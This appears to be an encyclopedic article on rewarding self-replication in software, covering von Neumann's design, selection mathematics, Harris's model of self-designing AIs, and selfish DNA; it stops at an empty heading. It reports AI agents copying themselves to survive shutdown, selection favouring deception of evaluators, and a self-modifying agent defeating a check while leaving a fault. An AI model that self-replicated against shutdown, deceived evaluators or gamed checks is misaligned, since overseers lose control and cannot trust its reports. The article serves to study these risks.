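# Objectives that reward self-replication in software agents, and their risks

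## What it means to reward a program for copying itself

A program self-replicates when it produces a working copy of itself that can produce further copies. A copying objective is a goal, score or selection rule that gives more credit for more copies. People have written self-replicating programs since the 1950s. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, was a study of evolution. Creeper, in 1971, was an experiment on an early computer network. The Morris worm of 1988 spread out of control to thousands of other people's machines.

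An objective that rewards self-replication creates feedback, because a program that copies itself well leaves behind more programs that copy themselves well, and each of those does the same. The usual purposes of software, such as sorting lists, don't have this effect. Biologists have studied this kind of feedback since Darwin, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### How a machine can copy itself

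It is not obvious that a machine can copy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann explained the difficulty in lectures he gave in Illinois in December 1949. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine must hold a complete description of it, plus rules for building it. So it seems that a machine can build only things simpler than itself. A machine that held a description of itself would also seem to need a description of that description inside it, and so on without end.

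Von Neumann avoided the regress by having the machine use a description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. One unit, the constructor A, reads the description from a tape and builds whatever it describes out of loose parts. A second unit, B, copies any tape symbol by symbol without interpreting it. A control unit, C, has B duplicate the tape and A build a machine from one of the duplicates, then attaches the other duplicate to the new machine and releases the pair. If the tape describes A, B and C, the result is another A, B and C with its own tape, ready to repeat the process. The tape does not have to describe itself, because B can copy it without a description. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, likens the design to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego. The detailed version, on a simulated grid, needed about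 200,000 cells for one machine and its tape, far more than the computers of the time could handle. Pesavento described a somewhat simplified implementation only some forty years later, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995).

Von Neumann then added a unit D, which stands for anything else the machine might do. With D described on the tape, the machine makes a D as a by-product each time it reproduces. He reasoned that a random change in the working parts of A, B or C would usually stop the machine from reproducing. A change in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C gives a sterile offspring. But a change in the description of D gives an offspring that copies itself as well as its parent did and carries an altered unit, D′, which it passes on. He called this the normal pattern of an inheritable mutation. He did not count growing crystals as self-reproducing because he held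 that a true self-reproducer must be capable of inheritable mutation.

A machine with a serious fault in its copying apparatus leaves no descendants, so the fault disappears with it. A fault in D doesn't stop the machine from reproducing, unless D helps with copying. Von Neumann cared mostly about D. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he saw self-reproduction and evolution as ways to get complex machines that could solve real problems.

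### Variation, heredity, fitness and selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, identifies the same three conditions as the core of the usual summaries. Fitness here means the average number of copies a variant leaves in the next generation, and selection means the change in a population when some heritable variants leave more copies than others.

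Nothing in the conditions mentions life, genes or purpose. Lewontin drew the conclusion that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. Programs qualify easily. Variation can come from a copying error, from a person who edits the code, or from a program that rewrites parts of itself. Heredity comes nearly free, since computers copy files exactly and a changed program passes on its change intact. (Exact copying also makes accidental variation rare, so a program that copies itself perfectly and that nobody edits will spread without evolving.)

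Selection doesn't require scarcity either, though many people assume it does. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, which is selection even without competition for food.

Two variants of bacteria may leave the same number of offspring per generation while one goes through its generations twice as fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives this as a case where a population evolves even though the variants have the same average number of offspring. One software variant may take seconds to copy and another hours, so it is sensible to measure fitness by counting copies over the same period of clock time. Rewarding copying also does not always leave a single variant. The encyclopedia describes a case where each of two variants does better when it is the rarer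 one, so the population can settle at a stable mixture and stop changing, even though which variant an individual has still affects how often it reproduces.

### Doubling times

When nothing limits its growth, a population of copies doubles in a fixed period called its doubling time. After n doublings, one copy has become 2ⁿ copies. Ten doublings give 1,024 copies, twenty give about a million, and thirty give a little over a billion. Thirty doublings take thirty days if the doubling time is one day, and thirty hours if it is one hour.

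Half of the billion copies appear in the last of the thirty doublings, and only a tenth of one percent exist after the first twenty, so anyone who watches the total sees very little for most of the period. Small differences in copying speed also become large differences in number. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments on RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy, in the presence of a chemical that slows the copying. The original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. After 41 minutes at these rates, one molecule of the original would become about a thousand, and one of the mutant about one and a half million. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and a change in the environment can create or remove an advantage.

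No real population keeps doubling indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Darwin, notes that even elephants would multiply without end if nothing checked them. In practice, food, space, disease and predators limit their numbers. Programs face limits such as memory, processor time, network capacity, the number of machines they can reach, and people who delete them. Thirty doublings is arithmetically possible, but forecasting a program's spread requires estimating when these limits will take hold.

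### Viruses, worms and payloads

Most self-replicating programs outside laboratories are viruses or worms. Under the definition in Cohen (1987), a virus infects other programs, which means that it changes their code so that they carry "a possibly evolved copy of itself". According to the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a virus runs only when its host program runs. A worm spreads from machine to machine over a network. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) defines it as a program that runs independently, consumes its host machine's resources to maintain itself, and can propagate "a complete working version of itself" to other machines.

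Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, objected that Cohen's formal definition of a virus was broad enough to cover compilers, text editors and ordinary file-transfer programs. He made the distinction most people now make, that viruses alter existing programs and worms do not, although a worm may carry a virus.

Spafford also distinguished a virus's payload from the part that handles its spread. The payload is whatever a self-spreading program does besides spreading, such as printing a message or wiping a disk, and it corresponds to von Neumann's D. The simplest viruses had no payload and did nothing significant except replicate, which shows that a program can spread in the wild without one. Spafford wrote in 1994 that many newly discovered viruses were still of this kind. A virus without a payload can still do harm, since he also found that many viruses were faulty and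 liable to cause damage their writers never intended.

### Four ways that copying comes to pay

In the most familiar case, someone designs a program to spread. A worm's writer puts that objective into the program, but only in a limited sense, because a simple worm follows instructions to copy itself without representing a goal or weighing alternatives. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) connected to tools that let it act on a computer over many steps. If someone instructed an AI agent to spread, the program would contain the objective in a fuller sense, because the agent could compare methods and switch when one failed.

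An experimenter can use the number of copies a program makes as its score. The experimenter runs a population of programs, counts the copies that each variant leaves, and continues with the most numerous. The score lies outside the programs, so none of them needs to contain copying as an aim. This arrangement is easy to confuse with ordinary breeding of software for a skill, in which the experimenter scores the programs on a task and copies the best as a reward.

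If programs copy themselves with heritable differences, the variants that copy more become more common, even if no program or person has that as an objective. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli set up something close to this in the 1950s, first on graph paper. *From Idea to Reality* describes the rules. Each square on a strip was either empty or held a whole number, and at every step a number n copied itself into the square n places away. When two numbers would have landed in the same square, a different number went there, which served as a mutation. The population adapted until it reached a stable state. Barricelli was disappointed because, however many mutations occurred, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

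The remaining route starts from a goal unrelated to copying. An AI agent with a long task might copy itself because several copies can finish sooner than one, or because a copy elsewhere can carry on if someone shuts the original down. The program contains an objective, but that objective doesn't reward copying for its own sake. Unlike a worm, the agent would stop copying itself if the copies stopped helping.

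How to change a program's copying behavior depends on where the objective sits. Someone who controls a program can change a goal inside it, and an agent that copies itself for the sake of its task may need only a different task or a firm prohibition. These changes don't remove selection from outside the program. As long as variants differ in how much they copy and pass that difference on, getting a different result requires changing the scoring rule, the environment or the accuracy of the copying. These cases can also overlap. Once a designer's worm exists in altered versions, selection acts on those versions whatever the designer intended. The same would hold for an agent's backup copies if they persisted, varied and made further copies.

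### Copies that end with the task

AI agents routinely start helpers. For example, an agent asked for a report might launch five more instances of the same model to search in parallel, collect their results and let them stop. The helpers exist for one job, under the control of the system that started them, and leave nothing behind that could start another generation, so it would be a mistake to count them as replication. They often share one stored set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that any copy needs to run, so no weights are copied.

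Biology has a close parallel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Dawkins distinguished germ-line replicators, which can have descendants indefinitely, from somatic ones, such as the genes in ordinary body cells, whose lines end when the body dies. Helper processes are like somatic replicators because their lines end with the task. It is better to test for self-replication by whether any line of copies can outlast the task and go on copying without the user than by the number of instances, since a large job may start thousands, or by whether a helper can start its own helpers. Some cases will be awkward, such as a helper that a fault leaves running, but that helper is self-replicating only if it also makes further working copies.

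### The question for the evidence

Von Neumann used D for whatever a self-replicating machine contains beyond its copying machinery. When a program is scored by the number of copies it makes, what happens to D depends on how it affects the rate of copying. If D helps the machine copy, selection should preserve it and perhaps improve it. If D takes time or space without helping, a variant without it copies faster and should replace the rest. If D makes no difference, nothing removes the errors that collect in it. The same applies to a useful function or a safety restriction that someone built into the program, and its value to the user matters only if it affects the rate of copying.

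Copies of the program use memory and processor time that belong to the owners of the machines, whether or not the program has a payload. People who delete copies become part of the environment, so a heritable difference that lets some copies escape deletion raises fitness just as faster copying does.

Barricelli changed his rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby, and groups of numbers then formed that reproduced together. In experiments in 1959 and 1960, he let rival groups compete for a location by playing a simple board game, with part of each group's sequence of numbers serving as its strategy. Skill at the game therefore helped a group gain space for its copies. The share of groups that played with some skill rose in several runs, but the improvement was not consistent from run to run. In at least one run, a parasite (a replicator that relies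 on another's copying machinery and so does not need its own) evolved and disrupted further improvement in its host.

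## What the mathematics of selection predicts

Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how quickly faster copiers replace a program that spends effort on anything besides copying, and how large a reward would prevent this. The numbers in the first example are hypothetical.

### Two variants and a cheat

Suppose variant A only copies itself and doubles in number each generation. Variant B spends a tenth of its effort on useful work, such as sorting its owner's files, and grows 1.8-fold. The ratio of A to B therefore rises by a factor of 2/1.8, or about 1.11, each generation. If A starts at 1% of the population, it is still below 3% after ten generations. There are 99 Bs for every A at the start, so A reaches half the population when (2/1.8)ⁿ = 99, which takes about 44 generations. Reaching 99% takes about 44 more.

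B keeps growing in number in this example, and by generation 44 each original B has about 170 billion descendants. But its share of the population falls, which lowers the average effort that the population spends on useful work from 9.9% to about 5%.

A smaller handicap delays this outcome but does not prevent it. If the useful work (or a safety check) took 1% of B's effort instead of 10%, A would need about 457 generations to reach half, which is fifteen months at one generation a day or nineteen days at one an hour.

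Now suppose programs that do the useful work can make more copies, for instance because they get extra processor time. The simulated world Avida rewards its self-copying programs for calculations in a similar way. If the bonus multiplies B's growth by w, B grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9w. B outgrows A only if 0.9w exceeds 1, so the bonus must be a little over 11%. With w = 1.3, B grows 2.34-fold and A's share shrinks.

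A bonus can also reward cheating. Variant C does no work but collects the bonus with probability p, because the check on the work sometimes passes it by mistake. Its average growth factor is 2(1 + p(w − 1)), or 2(1 + 0.3p) when w = 1.3. C outgrows B when 1 + 0.3p exceeds 1.17, which happens when p is above about 0.57. C therefore still outgrows B if the check catches four cheats in ten.

A bigger bonus helps by raising the threshold for p, which is (0.9w − 1)/(w − 1). This threshold is 0.8 when w = 2 and approaches 0.9 as w grows, but it can't exceed 0.9 because the cheat always saves the tenth of its effort that B puts into honest work. If honest work took half of B's effort, the limit would be 0.5, so the check must be stricter when the work takes more effort.

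### The Price equation

George Price found a rule in the early 1970s that covers any trait and any number of variants. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for populations that reproduce in generations, which is equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

- z is the trait, as a number for each variant. z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation.
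- f is fitness, and f̄ is average fitness.
- Cov(f, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.
- sₙ is the share of the new generation whose parents belonged to variant n. zₙ is the parents' value of the trait, z′ₙ is the average value among their offspring, and Σ means a sum over all variants.

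The covariance term is the effect of selection. The summation term is the effect of changes between parent and offspring, and it is zero when copying is exact.

Let z be the share of effort that goes into useful work, which is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. When the two are equally common, average fitness is 1.9 and the covariance is −0.005, so average effort on useful work falls from 5% to about 4.74% in one generation. When A is only 1% of the population, the fall is about a hundredth of a percentage point. Selection is slow while one variant is rare, which is another reason the early stages are easy to miss.

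The covariance between fitness and a trait doesn't depend on why the two are correlated. A trait that contributes nothing to copying will still spread if it tends to occur in programs that copy well. Even a valuable trait will become rarer if the programs that have it tend to copy badly.

If a trait is unrelated to copying, the covariance is zero and only copying errors change the trait's average. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reports this in very small language models that reproduced inside a closed environment. One line of models carried 100 facts that did not affect which offspring continued the line. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the current model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Hintze selected another line for copying accurately and with few resources. Its models copied a short story but never used it, and two deletions shortened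 the story by 40%, which reduced the resources needed for every later copy. The same line also lost its attention layer, a standard component of language models, because copying did not require it. By the end, a copy took less than a twenty-thousandth of the resources it had taken at the start. Each result comes from a single line rather than a competing population, so the figures show the direction of change better than its speed.

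### Fisher's theorem and where it fails

Fitness is itself a trait, so z can stand for f. If copying is exact, the Price equation then reduces to

Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄

where Var(f) is the variance of fitness, the average squared distance of the variants from the mean. This is a version of what Ronald Fisher in 1930 called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall, and it stops rising only when the variants that remain are equally fit.

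The theorem concerns only fitness, which can rise without any improvement in useful work. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.802 towards 2 while useful work falls towards zero. The simple form above also assumes that each variant's fitness is fixed. A cheat or parasite that lowers the fitness of everything around it can reduce average fitness as it spreads.

Mutation is the exception that Harris develops. Most random changes to a working organism or program do harm, so the sum in the Price equation is usually negative for fitness, and it can cancel the gain from selection. A population may then do better on a low, broad plateau of fitness than on a high, narrow peak, because the offspring of a parent on the narrow peak mostly land off it. Biologists call this the "survival of the flattest". For a peak shaped like a bell curve, Harris gives the long-run growth factor λ as

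λ = f_max × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here f_max is the fitness at the top of the peak, d is the number of directions in which mutation can move, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation size to the width of the peak. With d = 2, if mutations are as large as the peak is wide, ν is 1 and the population keeps 38% of the growth it would have at the top. A peak with a fitness of 2 then gives a growth factor of 0.76, and the population dies out. If mutations are a tenth of the width, the population keeps 90%, so a lower peak of 1.2 gives a growth factor of 1.09, and the population grows. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the prediction.

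Most program code is closer to the narrow peak. In Hintze's simplest self-copying model, every mutation that turned up was fatal.

The outcome also depends on whether selection rewards fitness itself or a proxy for it. Hintze ran one population in which the chance of becoming a parent depended only on copying speed. A mutant with damaged settings barely trained its offspring and therefore finished very quickly. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent places, and in generation 18 the population died out because the mutant's offspring could not copy themselves. When Hintze instead selected models by how many working offspring they could produce with a fixed amount of computation, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in sixteen generations.

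### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

Biological mutations are small and random, whereas an AI system that designs its own successor might change everything about it at once. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, published a model of this case in April 2026. The model takes up Hendrycks's concern in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection among AI systems could favor traits that harm people.

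In the model, every possible program is a point on an infinite branching tree. The root is the program that humans start with. Branches lead from each program to all the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability. No path leads back to an earlier program, because there are so many possible programs that a return is practically impossible. Harris calculates that a terabyte of memory could hold any of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs.

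A program's fitness is the amount of computing that humans allot to its descendants. They might base the amount on the program's score on some task, or on their own judgment after talking with it. Each program proposes its own successor, and humans can only choose whether to run it. This is a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control which systems get copied, rather than an ecosystem scenario, an open environment where no one has that control.

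Fitness is not guaranteed to rise in this model either. If each program has only one possible successor, there is nothing to select among, and the population follows that single path even if fitness falls to zero along it. Fitness can also stall if a good design is reachable only through a worse one.

For this reason Harris measures long-term success by a *lineage exponent*. If Z(s) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of a program has after s generations, the lineage exponent is the value that the s-th root of Z(s) approaches as s grows. It is an average growth factor per generation, equal to the geometric mean over generations of the average fitness of all descendants alive in each generation.

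Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while a second has a fitness of 1.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the expected size of the first lineage is 3 and that of the second is 1.5. Both are 3 after two generations, but after ten the first is still 3 and the second is 768. The lineage exponents of the two programs are 1 and 2, respectively.

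The geometric mean also matters for the cheat, C. If the check errs separately for each copy, C needs p above 0.57. If it instead fails for every cheat at once in some generations and for none in others, C's long-run growth factor is 2 × 1.3ᵖ. The threshold then rises to about 0.60, because uneven growth compounds to less than steady growth with the same average.

Harris proves that a lineage exponent never rises from a program to its descendants. A program's exponent already includes the prospects of its best branch, and most branches fall short of it. When all the exponents exist, the descendants of any program whose exponent is below the root's eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, even if they are numerous for a while. The exponents don't always exist, because the running average can oscillate forever. In one of Harris's examples, each program has two equally likely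 successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and the steps get smaller each generation so that fitness never reaches 2. The root's exponent is exactly 2. Only the line that takes the better branch every time keeps that exponent, and every other line's share of the population shrinks to zero.

Experiments with self-modifying software agents give some support to the idea that an agent's current score can be a poor guide to its long-term prospects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a tree of programming agents that rewrote their own code, and kept weaker versions as possible parents. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a standard set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have eliminated that lineage. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026),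 in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested how well different measures predicted the success of an agent's descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for two earlier methods that relied on the agent's own performance, and 0.63 and 0.78 for a method that pooled the results of all its descendants so far. That study defined success as good programming rather than a large number of copies, so its findings parallel Harris's result but do not test it.

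### Locked copies

To get fitness to rise reliably, Harris assumes that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a *locked copy* of itself, which has the same fitness and only produces further locked copies. If the fitness that programs can reach also has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

The proof compares growth rates. For any fitness level a just below the limit, some program with fitness above a will eventually appear, and its locked copies grow by more than a factor of a each generation. Every program outside the locked lines above a either has a fitness of a or less, or has a higher fitness but loses a fraction η of its offspring to one of those lines. The population outside those lines therefore grows by at most a factor of a each generation, so the locked lines take over. Because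 this holds for every a just below the limit, average fitness must approach the limit.

If each program has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, the geometric mean of average fitness will not settle below η times the best possible value. With η at 1%, that floor is only 1% of the best possible value, and average fitness can keep rising and falling above it.

The assumption is more plausible for programs than for animals because software is easy to copy exactly. Hintze points out that a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own mutation rate to zero. It is harder to ensure that every program, including those designed by other programs, keeps making locked copies at a steady rate. Humans could do this by always rerunning some of the old versions. But Harris's proof implies that locked copies, which design nothing new, would eventually fill almost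 the whole population.

If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so fit that it outgrows every locked copy made before it, even if most of its own offspring are failures. Harris shows that a large share of the population may then have near-zero fitness at any time while average fitness grows without bound.

Harris also considers how useful programs are to people, and treats usefulness as partly predictable from fitness. If the expected usefulness at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, then the population's expected usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness, whether that value is high or low. This guarantee fails if one bad program could cause unlimited harm, because even a share of bad programs that shrinks toward zero could outweigh the rest.

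### Deception as a source of fitness

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from a program's capability and one from its deception of the people who evaluate it. The two parts vary independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locked copies and a limit on fitness, the population converges to the maximum of both. Total fitness must approach its upper limit, as proved earlier, and it can do so only if both parts approach their maximums.

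Deception spreads in the model because it brings in computing, just as cheating spreads in variant C, and no program has to intend to deceive. But variant C saves effort by cheating instead of working, whereas deception takes no effort in Harris's model, so programs become very capable and very deceptive together. If capability and deception competed for the same effort, the population would settle on whichever mixture brought in the most computing, which could be better or worse for users depending on how easy the evaluators were to fool.

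Harris's remedy is to base reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human judgment. Misleading an evaluator would then not help a program reproduce. Harris concedes that programs could still engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The claim is only that objective criteria would not specifically promote deception of human evaluators.

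An automated check still has some probability p of passing a cheat. Zhang and colleagues found a case of this when they tried to fix a fault in which agents reported using tools they hadn't used. They automatically scored agents out of 2 for avoiding the fault. The agent that scored 2 had defeated the check and left the fault in place, while the runner-up, with 1.67, had partly fixed it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that agents gamed the check more often when the code wasn't hidden. A rule that gave the most copies to the top scorer would have chosen the cheat, and its score would have misled anyone who relied on it, even though no human evaluator took part.

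A criterion can also be objective, and impossible to game, and still give a bad result. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set populations of twenty AI agents to solve arithmetic problems. The agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. The simulation removed agents that went bankrupt and replaced them with agents whose instructions were altered versions of a profitable agent's. In one market, agents paid for every unit of text they produced, and wrong answers cost nothing. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In another, agents paid a fine for wrong answers and nothing for text, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none of them could have planned to exploit it. (The agents did not copy themselves either, so this is evidence about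 selection and not about self-replication.)

The charge for text correctly measured how much agents wrote, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also worked less out. Across all the agents, the correlation between accuracy and the amount of text was 0.82. The covariance term of the Price equation describes this effect, in which selection for writing less also lowered accuracy, a trait the charge did not cover. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations without selection to isolate the effect of rewriting instructions. Accuracy in those populations drifted up from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that the rewriting did not contribute to the collapse under selection.

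These results also bear on Harris's assumption that capability and deception are independent. If the two tended to occur together in real systems, selection on an objective measure of capability could increase deception even if no one rewarded it. On the other hand, the market that fined errors also used an objective rule and worked well. Its task was arithmetic, where a computer can check the answers. The proposal looks sound for tasks of that kind, but much weaker where the only available measure is a proxy for what people want.

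Harris calls the conclusions provisional and describes the model as extremely simplified. Programs in it don't communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another, and programs and humans don't adjust to each other's behavior. A program can't change how it designs successors in response to the rest of the population. The tree also rules out merging two codebases or reusing parts of an older system, which programmers do routinely. Usefulness is a simple sum over the running programs, with no effects from their interaction. The model assumes that humans keep control of the computing throughout, which Harris describes as true "at least at the time of writing".

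### What a resource ceiling changes

As long as there is free space, A's success reduces only B's share of the population. Once the space is full, a new copy needs room that something else occupies. The average growth factor must then be 1, so each variant's actual growth factor is its fitness divided by the average fitness, f̄. For B this is 1.8/f̄. B now loses about 0.1% of its numbers per generation when A is at 1%, about 5% when the two are equally common, and nearly 10% once A has almost taken over. The shares change as before, with the halfway point still at generation 44, but B's numbers now shrink instead of growing more slowly than A's.

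Ordinary work on a computer doesn't copy itself, so its growth factor is 1. Imagine a network with room for a million copies of a program, where the owners' own work fills 60% of the space. A program that starts as one copy and doubles each generation has 262,144 copies after eighteen generations, which all fit in the idle 40%. The nineteenth doubling needs room for 524,288 copies, more than the idle space holds, and the twentieth needs more than the entire network. The owners would notice almost nothing for eighteen generations and could lose all the space for their work in the next two. Buying a second network of the same size would delay this by one generation.

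How much the owners lose depends on how the machines divide their resources. If a processor splits its time equally among running programs, 100 ordinary jobs get half of the time when they share the processor with 100 copies and a tenth when they share it with 900, even though nothing attacks the jobs. If the machines give the copies only idle resources, the owners lose nothing. But a program that voluntarily yields to other jobs leaves fewer copies than a variant that doesn't, so selection favors the variant unless the machines enforce the limit.

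A ceiling also changes which traits selection favors. The fastest copier wins while there is empty space, but in a full system fitness depends as much on keeping a place as on filling a new one. If half of a variant's copies normally survive each generation, raising this to 60% increases fitness as much as copying 20% faster. Removing competitors also increases fitness, because it frees places for new copies.

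Competition for limited resources doesn't always become destructive. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs could overwrite one another and had to spend limited resources to copy themselves. They settled into stable, non-destructive strategies, even when they had to solve tasks together to get energy. Presumably, the joint tasks meant that a program gained more from leaving a neighbor intact than from overwriting it. A self-replicating program on a shared server would get no such benefit from leaving a payroll job intact.

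## Evidence from molecules, genomes and diseases

Biologists have decades of data on selection among things that copy themselves, such as molecules in test tubes, stretches of DNA inside cells, and a virus that spread across Australia.

### A virus that only had to multiply

The genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, is a single strand of RNA with genes for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In nature, the RNA needs these genes to get from one bacterium to the next. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, removed that need by supplying the RNA with the copying enzyme in a test tube. They wanted to know what would happen to the molecules if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply". They repeatedly moved a little of the product to a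 fresh tube and shortened the time between transfers, so that the molecules copied fastest had the advantage.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme now built RNA 2.6 times as fast, and each copy took only 17% as much building, so the number of molecules grew 15 times as fast. The shorter length alone accounts for about a sixfold gain. Mills and colleagues suggested that the molecule had also come to interact more efficiently with the enzyme. (Some retellings exaggerate the shrinkage. According to *Viruses and Evolution*, the RNA went from 4,217 units to 218 in 74 generations. But 17% of 4,217 is about 700, and each of the 74 transfers allowed several rounds of copying.)

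*Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes. Random fragments can't complete the copying process, so the RNA could lose only the parts that copying did not require.

The experiment by Mills and colleagues isolates the effect of a copying reward unusually well, because nothing else in the tube could favor one RNA molecule over another. They knew what the original RNA could do, so they could detect when it lost a function. The first function to disappear was the one that had sustained the virus in nature. They also kept frozen samples from every stage, and the ones they examined showed that the RNA had shrunk in a series of steps.

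The result depended on the experimenters supplying the enzyme. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA was not strictly self-replicating, since the enzyme did the copying. In von Neumann's terms, the enzyme was the copying unit, B, and supplying it made the RNA's own gene for the enzyme part of D. In a bacterium, an RNA without that gene would leave no copies unless another virus in the same cell made the enzyme.

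A later experiment, in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020), used RNA that had to encode the key part of its own copying enzyme. A molecule that lost this gene could copy itself only at the expense of molecules that still had it. Such parasites appeared spontaneously, as they do in simulated worlds of self-copying programs. Making a function necessary for copying kept it in the population, but not in every member.

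### Selfish DNA

A cell copies all of its DNA when it divides, including sequences that do nothing for it. If a sequence can insert extra copies of itself elsewhere in the genome, the cell will copy those too. In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) trace wide interest in this idea to two papers published together in 1980, one by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and one by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza.

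Orgel and Crick (1980), in *Selfish DNA*, defined selfish DNA as DNA that spreads by forming additional copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the organism's traits. They offered it as an answer to the old puzzle of why some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans. It seemed implausible that a salamander needed 20 times as many different genes.

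In Orgel and Crick's account, selection within a genome favors sequences that keep spreading, while selection among organisms works against organisms that carry too much useless DNA, because copying it takes energy. They compared such DNA to a "not-too-harmful parasite" and explained why organisms don't get rid of it. If a useless sequence puts its carrier at a disadvantage proportional to the sequence's share of the genome, then 1,000 letters in a genome of a billion create a disadvantage of one in a million. Selection needs several million generations to remove such a sequence. A disadvantage this small also creates little pressure to evolve a way of deleting the sequence.

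The definition was too strict, since a sequence may slightly help or harm its host and still be common because it spreads itself. Later the same year, Orgel, Crick and Sapienza proposed a better test in a second article, *Selfish DNA*. A repeated sequence is parasitic if it is common mainly because it spreads efficiently within genomes, and useful if it is common mainly because its carriers reproduce well. They added that selection would affect where the copies end up. A sequence that inserts itself at random will often break a gene and disappear along with its host, so sequences that land between genes have an advantage. Copies next to essential genes may also last longer because they are harder to delete without harming the host.

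### How hosts respond

Much of the later research concerns transposable elements, sequences that can move or copy themselves to new places in a genome. They make up about 45% of a typical mammal's genome, according to *Positive Selection Targeted Primate Genes that Encode Transposable Element Repressors* (2026). *Navigating the brain and aging* (2024) reports that less than 0.05% of them can still move in humans. An element that gives its host no advantage accumulates mutations until it can no longer move, but the cell keeps copying what is left of it.

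As Orgel and Crick predicted, hosts have evolved defenses, and mutations have helped some elements escape them. Mammals have a large family of proteins called KRAB zinc-finger proteins (more than 400 in mice), many of which attach to particular elements and keep them inactive. *The evolutionary entanglement of flipons with zinc fingers and retroelements* (2025) describes how elements escape by losing the sequence that a protein recognizes, or by changing a single letter of it, and how new proteins then evolve that recognize the altered element. The same review also gives reasons to doubt that the whole family is part of this arms race, because only about two-thirds of the sequences these proteins attach to are transposable elements, and many of those can't move.

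Defenses also have drawbacks. A cell can switch an element off, or let it produce RNA and then destroy the RNA. Both limit the element's copying, but *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution* (2026) notes that only switching it off saves the energy the element would have used. However, switching elements off can accidentally silence useful genes nearby. Huang and Lee (2024), in *Blessing or curse*, simulated this kind of silencing, which slows elements without fully stopping them. Hosts and elements coexisted stably under a wide range of conditions because the strength of the silencing depended on the number of copies.

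Chambeyron, Pélisson and colleagues conclude in *Host-transposable element coexistence* (2026) that hosts resist transposable elements, tolerate them and exploit them. Some of the best examples of exploitation come from retroviruses that inserted themselves into the DNA of eggs or sperm long ago. Mammals now use some of the leftover sequences to control their own genes, and *The maternal KRAB-ZFP ZFPOBI1 reveals structural constraints governing ERV transcriptional co-option* (2026) describes this reuse as necessary for normal development from egg to adult. Proteins that once packaged such elements now serve as immune sensors in the brain, according to *Neurodegenerative diseases reflect the reciprocal roles played by retroelements in regulating memory* (2024).

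*On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) argues that the great majority of the elements spread by copying themselves within genomes, not because they were useful to their hosts, and that their functions are "for themselves, not for us". Orgel and Crick expected hosts to find an occasional use for selfish DNA, but only for a minority of copies that happened to be in the right places.

### The virulence trade-off

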